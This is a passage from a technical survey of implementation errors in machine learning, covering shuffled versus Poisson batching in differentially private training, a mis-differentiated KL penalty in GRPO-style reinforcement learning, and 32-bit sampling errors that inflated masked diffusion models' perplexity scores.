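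More noise narrows the gap in absolute terms. With σ = 1.3, the shuffled ε is at least eight times the Poisson ε, but the lower limits in the table are still below 1. When ε is large enough, and the guarantee therefore very weak, Poisson subsampling is less private than a fixed order, because an example can land in many batches by chance.

The simplified procedure publishes every noisy total, whereas a company may release only the finished model. Hiding the intermediate steps does not in general improve the guarantee for the kind of loss functions that neural networks have, according to a 2024 proof by Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai. That proof covers Poisson subsampling, however, so it does not settle whether hiding them helps with shuffled training.

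### Audits of shuffled training

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the leakage by attacking shuffled training. For each batch, their attacker records how strongly the noisy update points along the target example's gradient. The attacker doesn't know which batch contains the target, so it considers every possible position. It computes how probable the whole sequence of readings would be with the real target and with a blank in its place, then takes the ratio. If the ratio is high, the attacker guesses that the target is real.

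They tested this attack with three kinds of attacker. The "natural" attacker controls only the target's gradient. The "partially informed" attacker also inserts one gradient, pointing the opposite way, into each batch that lacks the target. The "worst-case" attacker controls every gradient, which makes this an attack on the simplified procedure.

For the worst case, they took the settings from two well-known papers on private training. Soham De and colleagues, who trained image classifiers, said that they shuffled the data but reported the privacy figure for Poisson sampling. Xuechen Li and colleagues, who trained language models, did not mention shuffling, but their code shuffled the data. About two-thirds of the 101 combinations of noise level, batches and epochs showed a substantial gap. The table gives the largest gap for each dataset, with δ = 10⁻⁵ and 95% confidence.

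| Dataset | Noise σ | Batches per epoch | Epochs | Claimed ε | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.87 | 195 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
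| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |

An ε of 3 limits the odds ratio to about 20, and an ε of 12.73 allows about 340,000. But these measurements come from simulating the simplified procedure ten million times for each setting, and Annamalai and colleagues did not extract anything from the published models.

Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training on a smaller scale. They trained a small image classifier on 10,000 pictures of clothing with a claimed ε of 1.0 and ran the partially informed attack a million times. The measured ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96, below the claimed value, with batches of 1,000. They suspect that the attack is weaker with larger batches because the ordinary gradients interfere with its measurements.

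The privacy loss measured with the natural attacker never exceeded the claimed value. With ordinary gradients in the other positions, a blank doesn't stand out, so the attacker has to find a lone 1 among zeros, much as under Poisson subsampling. The evidence that shuffling exposes people in ordinary datasets is therefore weak. The published guarantees are still wrong, because differential privacy has to hold whatever the other records contain, and that worst-case guarantee is why it is preferable to a list of failed attacks.

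Many programs don't even shuffle fully. Some data loaders shuffle only within a buffer, so a record near the start of the file is always used early in training. Others split the file into batches, then shuffle the batches, which keeps neighboring records together. With a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured 0.09 for full shuffling, 0.29 for a buffer of 1,000 records out of 10,000, and 1.00 for batching first. A search of public code, mostly for training without privacy, found about 290 files that batch first and 10,800 that shuffle first.

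### Making Poisson subsampling practical

One remedy is to change the code to match the proof. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does this for large datasets with *truncated* Poisson subsampling. The program draws each batch by Poisson subsampling but sets a maximum size B. It drops the excess examples from batches that are too large and fills smaller ones with dummy examples of zero weight, so that the hardware always processes batches of the same size. To draw the batches without random access to the data, many machines assign batch numbers to the records in parallel and then group the records by number.

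Truncation changes the procedure slightly, so the privacy proof needs a correction. If Ψ is the probability that a random batch exceeds B, the correction adds at most

T · (1 + e^ε) · Ψ

to δ. Ψ shrinks very quickly as B grows. With an average batch of 65,536 examples and ε = 5, a maximum 4% above the average makes the addition negligible.

They tested the method by training models to predict clicks in a dataset of 46 million online advertisements. At the same noise level, truncated Poisson subsampling and shuffling gave about equally good predictions. But at ε = 5, shuffling needs more noise for the same guarantee, and it did worse even with the least noise that their lower bounds allowed. Shuffling did slightly better only with weak guarantees, where Poisson subsampling needs more noise. Without privacy protection, Poisson subsampling did worse, probably because it leaves some examples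 unused (about 37% after one epoch and 0.7% after five).

Poisson sampling also slows training only modestly. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that private training with Opacus was 2.6 to 8 times slower than ordinary training, but most of the extra time went into computing a separate gradient for each example, which DP-SGD needs under any sampling scheme. Their own JAX program draws proper Poisson batches, processes them in blocks of fixed size and ignores the surplus gradients, and it was only about 1.2 times slower than ordinary training in PyTorch. Those tests used a small image dataset, so they provide little evidence about how much fetching random records from disk would slow training.

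Google has since used truncated Poisson subsampling to train a language model. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes drawing the batches inside the data-loading program during training, and reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

A second remedy keeps most of the convenience of shuffling. *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) assigns each example to a randomly chosen batch, independently of the other examples. Every example still appears exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary. A blank record no longer takes another record's place in a batch, so it no longer leaves the trace it left under shuffling. A program that already shuffles can implement the scheme by cutting the shuffled data into batches of suitably random sizes.

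Balls-and-bins sampling is never less private than shuffling, and in the practical settings the team tested, it was about as private as Poisson subsampling or more so. Prediction quality was also similar. But the team could only estimate ε by repeated random simulation, with an upper bound that holds with high probability. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) now provides explicit formulas for upper and lower bounds.

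### Results from 2026

The mismatch persists despite these remedies. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, write that most practical implementations still shuffle the data but report the privacy guarantee computed for Poisson sampling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that many large-scale implementations use shuffling for efficiency.

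Ertan and van Dijk also prove a limit on how little noise shuffled training can use. For one epoch with M updates, either the noise satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or some attacker can bring the sum of the false positive and false negative rates down to 1/2 + 1/(2√(4π ln M)). With 10,000 updates, the noise threshold is about 0.23 and the sum of the error rates about 0.55, where blind guessing gives 1. Earlier lower bounds had to be computed numerically for each setting. The same limit applies to balls-and-bins sampling and, up to a constant factor, to Poisson subsampling, so a better sampling scheme cannot rescue a program with very little noise. The published settings in the audit table all use more noise than the one-epoch threshold, which means that the theorem alone doesn't explain their gaps.

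The "corrected analysis" that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 concerns division by a private batch size. It assumes Poisson subsampling throughout, so it neither confirms nor removes the gap between shuffling and Poisson subsampling, but it does affect programs that sample correctly. They found in the Opacus code that version 0.13 divided by the actual size of each batch, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down.

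## A penalty term whose gradient is wrong: KL regularization in language-model training

Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's scores while pulling it away from the fluent, general-purpose model it started as. Training programs often add a penalty to limit this drift. A widely copied version measures the drift correctly on average but differentiates the measurement incorrectly, so the penalty pushes the model back by the wrong amount. The error is in the published formula as well as the code, so a faithful reimplementation has it too.

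### Policy gradients and the penalty

A language model's *policy* π is the probability distribution from which it draws its response to a given prompt, and π(y) is the probability of the response y. The training program samples responses and gives each a reward r(y), such as 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. The aim is to raise E[r(y)], the average reward over responses drawn from π.

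The reward of a finished response has no useful derivative with respect to the model's parameters, but the probability of the response does. Let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the parameters. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

∇E[r(y)] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)].

The last expression, the *policy gradient*, is an average over responses, so the program can estimate it from a sample. Programs usually subtract from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient.

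Training on reward alone can teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, write strange text or lose other skills. Many programs therefore maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, ref).

Here ref is the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π, ref) = E[log(π(y) / ref(y))].

KL(π, ref) is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the arguments generally gives a different number, because KL(ref, π) averages over responses from the reference model rather than from π.

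### Three estimators of the divergence

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response, so programs estimate it from samples. The usual formulas come from a blog post by the AI researcher John Schulman. With w = ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The first, k1, is the definition without the averaging. It is unbiased, meaning right on average, but noisy, and it can be negative for a single response even though the divergence never is. Schulman (2020) recommends k2 in *Approximating KL Divergence* as a good though biased estimator, then derives k3, which removes the bias while keeping the noise low. It adds w − 1 to k1, which leaves the average unchanged because w averages Σ π(y) · ref(y)/π(y) = 1. k3 is usually less noisy than k1, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that it can have infinite variance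 when the two models differ greatly on rare responses.

Schulman's post was about estimating the value of the KL divergence. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put k3 directly into the loss that the training program differentiates. They did this in GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to each prompt against one another. According to Liu and colleagues, the DeepSeek team justified the choice by citing Schulman's point that k3 is unbiased. DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and many projects adopted the same loss.

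### The missing half of the derivative

The average of an estimator k depends on the policy in two ways. The policy appears inside the formula for k, and it also determines how often each response comes up. The product rule gives one term for each:

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)].

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in machine learning, treats the sampled responses as fixed data, so if k is in the loss, it computes only the first term. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives that term for each estimator.

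For k1, the reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 = ∇log π(y). Its average is

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Used as a loss, k1 imposes no penalty and only adds noise. The whole gradient of the divergence must then be in the second term:

∇KL(π, ref) = E[log(π(y)/ref(y)) ∇log π(y)].

This is the intended gradient. A program obtains it, as older methods did, by subtracting β · k1 from the reward and not differentiating k1.

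For k2, the chain rule gives ∇k2 = log(π(y)/ref(y)) ∇log π(y), which is the expression inside the intended average. So k2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, draws the same distinction between k2 and k3.

For k3, the derivative is ∇k3 = (1 − w) ∇log π(y). The part with the 1 averages zero, which leaves

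−E[w ∇log π(y)] = −Σ ref(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇KL(ref, π).

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos point out that k3 penalizes drift only by accident, because its entire expected gradient comes from the extra term w − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant λ leaves the estimate of the divergence unbiased but multiplies the expected gradient by λ, so the penalty disappears when λ = 0.

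### A model with two tokens

Suppose the model writes one token, chosen from two. The policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5. A token's logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. As the first token's logit rises, log π changes at a rate of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for the first token and −0.8 for the second.

The log-ratios log(π/ref) are log 1.6 = 0.470 and log 0.4 = −0.916, so the intended gradient is

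0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222.

It is positive, so raising the logit increases the penalty, and training pushes the logit down. The table compares the three estimators when the program differentiates them as losses.

| Estimator | Value for each token | Average value | Derivative for each token | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470, −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.2, −0.8 | 0 |
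| k2 | 0.110, 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.094, 0.733 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.095, 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.075, 1.2 | 0.300 |
| Exact | | 0.193 | | 0.222 |

Here the k3 gradient is about a third too large. Adjusting β cannot correct this in general, because the ratio between the k3 gradient and the correct gradient changes as the policy changes. At (0.55, 0.45), the k3 gradient is 0.0500 and the correct gradient is 0.0497, but at (0.99, 0.01) they are 0.49 and 0.045.

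Combined with a reward, the two penalties also lead to different final policies. The best policy under the intended objective is proportional to ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Under the opposite divergence, it is β · ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the first token has a reward of 1, the second has a reward of 0 and β is 0.1, the second token's final probability is about 0.005% under the intended objective and 4.8% under the opposite divergence.

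A re-run repeats the same updates and gets the same rewards, and its training charts look normal. The *GRPO Trainer* page in Hugging Face's documentation for the training library TRL lists a "kl" metric that records the average divergence from the reference model. A chart of this metric can be accurate even when the gradient is wrong, because k3 estimates the divergence itself correctly.

A property test compares the program's gradient with the exact gradient in a case small enough to calculate. Tang and Munos did this with 100 possible responses. As they drew more samples, the error of the correct estimators kept shrinking, but the errors of k1 and k3 used as losses leveled off, which is a sign of bias. When they used each gradient to pull a policy toward a distant reference model, the divergence grew with k1 as a loss and fell slowly with k3 as a loss.

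### The effect of a token on later tokens

Tang and Munos found a second error, which can occur even with a correct estimator. Because a language model writes token by token, the divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each position. Many programs compute a separate loss at each position and add up the gradients. This omits the effect of an early token on which later positions the model reaches, and those positions may carry a large penalty.

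Suppose a model and its reference model both start with A or B, each with probability 0.5. The two models agree after A but have a divergence of 1 after B. The penalty at the first position is zero, so a token-by-token loss does nothing to discourage B. The full gradient with respect to B's logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, so gradient descent makes B less likely.

In the full gradient, the weight on each token is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response:

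E[Σₜ (Σₛ≥ₜ log ρₛ) ∇log π(yₜ)],

where ρₛ is the ratio of the policy's probability for token s to the reference model's. A token-by-token loss with a correct estimator keeps only s = t. With k3, the result is odder still. Each position contributes the gradient of KL(ref, π), but the text leading up to it comes from π, so the sum is not even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

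Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same expected gradient, but their proof treats the whole response as a single action. A program that applies k2 separately to each token still makes this second error, because it leaves out the later tokens.

### Experiments with language models

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions in the MATH dataset, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Every update used five fresh responses to each question, sampled from the current model.

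| Estimator | Position | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

Llama was unstable with k1 in the loss at every β except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term's noise caused the instability, since the term has no effect on average. Where Qwen's training stayed stable, the model performed about as well as it did when trained without a penalty, as the derivation predicts.

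The two-token example helps explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. Putting k3 there computes only the second term of the product rule, which for k3 is ∇KL(π, ref) − ∇KL(ref, π). In the example, this is 0.222 − 0.300 = −0.078, which has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model.

Shah and colleagues then tested models from the two stable set-ups on two sets of math problems and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. They averaged accuracy over 32 attempts per question and three training seeds. Both Qwen and Llama did better with k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, than with k3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, Qwen's relative gain was 6.21% on math and 19.06% on science. Llama gained more on math (15.94%) than on science (3.65%), so the results don't show that the correct gradient helps most on unfamiliar subjects.

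Putting k1 in the reward corrects the direction of the divergence and also counts the effect on later tokens, so the gains could come from either change. A weaker penalty (smaller β) gave better scores in both set-ups, and k3 in the loss held the model closer to the reference model as measured by KL(ref, π), so some of the disadvantage of k3 in the loss may come from a stronger restraint at the same β. Shah and colleagues say their measurements of divergence and randomness do not explain the gap.

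In a further test, they put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores both terms of the product rule. Qwen then did better than with k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the gradient mattered, not just the choice of estimator.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, found larger differences when they trained a language model to solve Sudoku puzzles. Their model fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the reward rose at first and then fell to zero. With k3 it stayed low, and with k2 it climbed steadily. They attribute k3's failure to the ratio w, which can become enormous when it covers a whole response.

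### When the wrong penalty works

Many successful models have been trained with the k3 loss, and there is some mathematical reason to expect this. Both divergences are zero only when the policy matches the reference model, so k3 still pulls the policy toward the reference. When the two models are close, w is near 1 and −log w is almost equal to 1 − w, so the two gradients are nearly equal.

Tang and Munos saw the same in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH questions and plotted reward against divergence. The k3 loss and a correct gradient produced similar curves, probably because the model stayed close to its reference. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence between them, which started out large. A correct token-by-token gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss reduced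 it only a little. A gradient that also counted each token's effect on later tokens reduced it fastest. They speculate that k3 and a correct gradient might also give different results in long reinforcement learning runs, where a model can move far from its reference.

The penalty may also matter little because training often works well without it. When Shah and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run with no penalty did best. But in some runs that used samples from out-of-date copies of the model, training was unstable without a penalty, and adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it.

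Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, defend leaving later tokens out of each token's penalty. Models that reason at length write very long responses, and the full gradient penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it. They found that this does not help when the rewards are reliable, and they recommend a token-by-token penalty even though the full gradient matches the stated objective. This is a reasonable case for a different objective, but it doesn't justify k3, whose gradient they also list as biased. With their method, a small model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. The method also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of recent versions, so the result does not isolate the effect of the estimator.

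### Corrections

DeepSeek has since corrected the formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model, multiplies k3 by the ratio π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the slightly older policy that produced the samples. The report presents this as a correction for the age of the samples, but it also repairs the gradient when the samples are fresh. The ratio then equals 1, yet it still has a derivative, ∇log π(y), which supplies the missing term. For each sample, the weight on ∇log π(y) becomes

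(w − 1 − log w) + (1 − w) = −log w = log(π(y)/ref(y)),

exactly as with k2. Zhang and Ba arrive at the same remedy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights each version of the penalty needs when the samples come from an older policy.

The DeepSeek report links the old formula to unstable training. The problem comes from tokens that the policy has made much less likely than the reference model does. In the two-token example with a policy of (0.99, 0.01), the second token is sampled about once in a hundred times. When it is, the derivative of k3 is 48.5, compared with 3.9 for the correct estimator. For the other 99 samples, the derivative of k3 is slightly too small.

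The older remedy, putting k1 in the reward, conflicts with how GRPO normalizes rewards. The original method subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, show that a penalty inside the reward changes both quantities and so distorts the objective. If all the responses to a prompt are correct, for example, their rewards differ only in the penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β, so a tiny penalty has as much effect as a large one. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using a method without the division.

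Yao and colleagues instead calculate GRPO's usual score from the reward alone, then subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from each token onward. This includes the effect on later tokens and needs no extra passes through the model. In their main test with a large model, the method raised the share of math problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Their results favor counting the later tokens, but Zhang and Ba advise against it for long reasoning, so the best form of the penalty remains unsettled.

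Tang and Munos named two open-source projects that their findings might affect, TRL and Open Instruct (the training code behind the Tülu 3 language models). TRL's 2026 documentation still gives the plain k3 formula for the penalty, but β now defaults to zero, which turns the penalty off. Hugging Face explains the default by citing studies that found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO, and does not mention the gradient error. For users who want the penalty, Hugging Face's *Paper Index* describes an option, `use_bias_correction_kl`, that applies DeepSeek's correction. The settings Hugging Face lists for reproducing DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2 use β = 0.001, while those for several later GRPO variants, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, set it to zero. Another library, Prime-RL, seems to have removed the penalty from its loss, according to Shah and colleagues.

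## Text sampling in 32-bit arithmetic: masked diffusion models

The sampling formula for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks, was correct on paper, unlike the faulty KL penalty. The code followed the formula, but 32-bit numbers could not represent some of the random values it needs. The generated text was therefore less varied than the models' probabilities implied. Predictable text does better on the usual quality score, so for a time these models appeared to beat ordinary language models, which write from left to right.

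### Filling in the blanks

A masked diffusion model starts from a sequence made up entirely of masks, or blank placeholders, often 1,024 of them. At each of N steps, a neural network takes the whole sequence as input and gives every possible token a probability at every masked position. The program then chooses at random, separately for each masked position, whether to fill it and with which token. Once filled, a position doesn't change. Under the usual schedule, the program fills each masked position with probability 1/k when k steps remain, so the probability rises from 1/N at the first step to 1 at the last.

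If the program fills two positions in the same step, it draws their tokens independently, so the tokens may not fit together. For example, "Francisco" is a good guess only if the word before it is "San". Researchers tried thousands of steps because with more steps, the program fills fewer positions at once, and the text should follow the model's probabilities more closely.

The program makes both decisions in one draw, choosing from the 50,257 tokens of the vocabulary and one more option, "stay masked". It assigns probability μ/k to a token that the network gives probability μ, and probability 1 − 1/k to "stay masked".

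### Generative perplexity and entropy

To score generated text, researchers usually have another model, GPT-2 Large, read it and predict each token from the ones before. *Generative perplexity* is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁)),

where p is the scorer's probability and n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 100 means that the scorer was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely tokens. Lower values are supposed to mean better text, but a text that repeats itself is also easy to predict.

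*Entropy* measures the variety of tokens in a text. It equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of the text. It is zero when one token is repeated throughout and 6.93 when the text has 1,024 tokens, all different. Most small models of this kind train on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured an average entropy of 5.43 for its texts, with most between 5.2 and 5.7.

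The logarithm of generative perplexity equals the divergence of the generated text from the scorer's distribution plus the entropy of the generated text. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by d, perplexity falls by a factor of e^d, even though the text is no closer to the scorer's distribution. This entropy is measured over whole texts, and entropy computed from single-token counts only roughly approximates it.

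By 2024, three papers had reported that masked diffusion models with enough sampling steps achieved lower generative perplexity than left-to-right models. They were *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data* (2024) and the papers that introduced SEDD and MDLM, two models that still serve as baselines.

### The Gumbel-max trick

To draw from a list of probabilities π₁, …, π_K, the programs used the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each option, the program draws a random number uᵢ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

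gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ),

which follows a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the option with the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ. In exact arithmetic, option i wins with probability πᵢ.

The trick works like a race between alarm clocks. Picking the largest log πᵢ + gᵢ is the same as picking the smallest (−log uᵢ)/πᵢ, which behaves like the waiting time for a clock that rings at random at an average rate of πᵢ. A clock with twice another's rate is twice as likely to ring first.

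In exact arithmetic, g has no upper limit. But the largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so a 32-bit g cannot exceed 16.64. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is 36.74.

The limit of 16.64 affects unlikely tokens, even though half of all draws are below 0.37. At the first of 10,000 steps, a token with probability 0.001 has a probability on the list of 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million, and the logarithm of that is −16.1. "Stay masked" has a log-probability of almost exactly zero. The token can win only with a draw close to the limit, and even the largest possible draw gives it a score of just 0.52. A token with probability 0.0001 can score at most −1.79, and "stay masked" scores less than that only 0.3% of the time.

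The program makes about 51 million draws at the first step, one for each token at each position. In exact arithmetic, about three of them would exceed 16.64.

### Lower temperature and uneven filling

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, derived the probabilities that the truncated draws produce. With the options sorted from least to most probable, option n wins with probability

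πₙ′ = πₙ (β₁ + β₂ + … + βₙ),

where no β is negative. A more probable option has all the terms of a less probable one and some of its own, so its multiplier is at least as large. The cut-off therefore widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Lowering the *temperature* does the same deliberately: it raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results.

When "stay masked" is by far the most likely option, the multiplier is close to exp(−2⁻²⁴/π). A clock with rate π cannot ring before time 2⁻²⁴/π, and the "stay masked" clock may already have rung by then, which ends the race. The table shows the fraction of its correct probability that a token keeps at the first step. The figures are approximate because the formula ignores the coarse spacing of 32-bit numbers just below the limit.

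| Token's probability | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 94% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 94% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 55% | 0.3% | almost 0 |

More steps make the distortion worse, because each step has a smaller chance of filling a position. Toward the end of a run, that chance rises and the distortion fades.

The cut-off hardly affects common tokens and nearly eliminates rare ones, so it is closer to a filter that removes tokens below a minimum probability than to a change in temperature. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes it as such a filter.

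The cut-off also changes which positions fill first. The program fills a position at almost exactly the correct rate when the network is certain of one token, but when the network spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, the formula gives only 55% of the correct rate at the first of 10,000 steps. The program therefore tends to fill the predictable positions first, and later choices depend on them.

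Zheng and colleagues think this uneven filling causes most of the loss of diversity. Their evidence is that their own sampler, which picks one masked position uniformly at random and then draws its token, loses little diversity in 32-bit arithmetic. But this sampler also draws from the network's probabilities without dividing them by the number of steps, so a token with probability 0.001 is far above the cut-off. The comparison removes both effects at once, so it can't show which one matters more.

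### How falling diversity exposed the error

Zheng and colleagues first re-ran the released models with the original code, varying the number of steps. They reproduced the reported result that at around 2,000 steps, the masked models' perplexity fell below that of the left-to-right model. Near 50,000 steps, it fell below 15. Real web text scores about 17, so by this measure the models' text was better than human writing.

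The generated text was very poor. One SEDD sample included the phrase "From the right lane from a lane lane lane". Entropy was lower than for the left-to-right model at every setting and kept falling as the number of steps increased. In theory, more steps should bring the samples closer to the model's true distribution, so entropy should have levelled off at that distribution's value. The continued fall was a better warning than any single value, since ordinary web pages can also have an entropy of 5.2.

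Changing the sampling from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic restored the entropy. A third version separated the effect of the cut-off from other effects of precision by using 64-bit arithmetic with the random numbers rescaled to stop at the 32-bit limit. Only the sampling code differed between versions, and each version generated eight texts in 2,048 steps.

| How the program sampled | Entropy | Generative perplexity |
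|---|---|---|
| In 32-bit arithmetic | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| In 64-bit arithmetic | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| In 64-bit arithmetic with the 32-bit cut-off | 5.12 | 28.64 |

Eight texts is a very small sample, but the cut-off alone reproduces a fourfold difference in perplexity. By the identity above, the measured entropy drop of 0.49 would reduce perplexity by a factor of only 1.6. Either the entropy of whole texts fell much more than the single-token counts suggest, or the filtered text was closer to GPT-2's distribution.

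With 64-bit sampling and 64 texts per setting, the masked models' perplexity was around 100, while the left-to-right model's was below 40. For a fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues sampled correctly and lowered the temperature on purpose. At equal entropy, the left-to-right model still had much lower perplexity.

### Why re-runs agreed

A new seed or a different computer would not have helped, because the limit of 16.64 comes from the number format. The left-to-right baseline also used 32-bit numbers, but it draws one token at a time from the full probabilities, so the cut-off barely affects it, and the error favored the same side of the comparison every time.

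Agreement between teams was weak evidence too. MDLM's code descends from SEDD's. *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion* used a different library, JAX, but JAX's standard sampling function relies on the same trick, so a reimplementation from scratch could easily have reproduced the flawed result. According to *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*, an appendix to *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion* had already mentioned that the trick suppresses probabilities below about 10⁻⁸. Others had therefore noticed the rounding before Zheng and colleagues showed that it had determined the outcome of the comparison.

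A property test can check the sampler without a language model. The test gives the sampler 1,000 equally likely tokens and a 1-in-10,000 chance of filling a masked position, then draws ten million times. A correct sampler fills the position about 1,000 times, and a 32-bit sampler far less often.

### Which rankings survived

Some results held after the correction. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) sampled every available baseline again at both precisions, and its models beat the other diffusion models at both.

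*Consistent Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also gives both sets of scores for small models that one team trained on the same data. The table shows perplexity after 1,024 steps, with entropy in brackets. Each score comes from 32 texts.

| Model | 64-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 40.2 (5.6) | 39.9 (5.4) |
| MDLM | 97.7 (5.6) | 42.4 (5.4) |
| DUO, which starts from random tokens instead of masks | 85.4 (5.6) | 74.8 (5.5) |
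| The team's new masked model | 53.4 (5.5) | 25.7 (5.2) |
| The same model, tuned for perplexity | 33.8 (5.4) | 17.1 (5.2) |

The new model beats MDLM in both precisions. Two other comparisons reverse, although the paper calls the trends consistent. MDLM is well ahead of DUO in 32-bit arithmetic and behind it in 64-bit. The untuned new model easily beats the left-to-right model in 32-bit but loses to it in 64-bit, repeating the original mistake. The tuned version stays ahead of the left-to-right model, but its entropy is 0.2 lower, and by the identity that difference alone could account for the whole lead. With four steps, MDLM scores about 1,655 in either precision, as expected, because the cut-off matters only when each step fills few positions.

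### Sampling practice in 2026

Many papers now report sampling in 64-bit arithmetic. *Beyond Masks* (2026) uses it for all text generation. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) does too, and raises the temperature of its own model until the entropy matches that of the masked models it is compared with. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a slightly less accurate explanation of the problem, attributing it to network outputs that become too small to represent, and converts those outputs to 64-bit. Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to the random draws, so the conversion helps only if the program also makes the draws in 64-bit.

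Researchers can still reduce diversity when the arithmetic is correct, commonly through nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together account for, say, 90% of the probability. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) combines it with 64-bit sampling, and MDLM's entropy after 1,024 steps is then 5.17, the same value that Zheng and colleagues measured with the 32-bit error. Readers can see the nucleus sampling setting, unlike the 32-bit error. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) also states its nucleus sampling setting and lists entropy beside perplexity in its tables.

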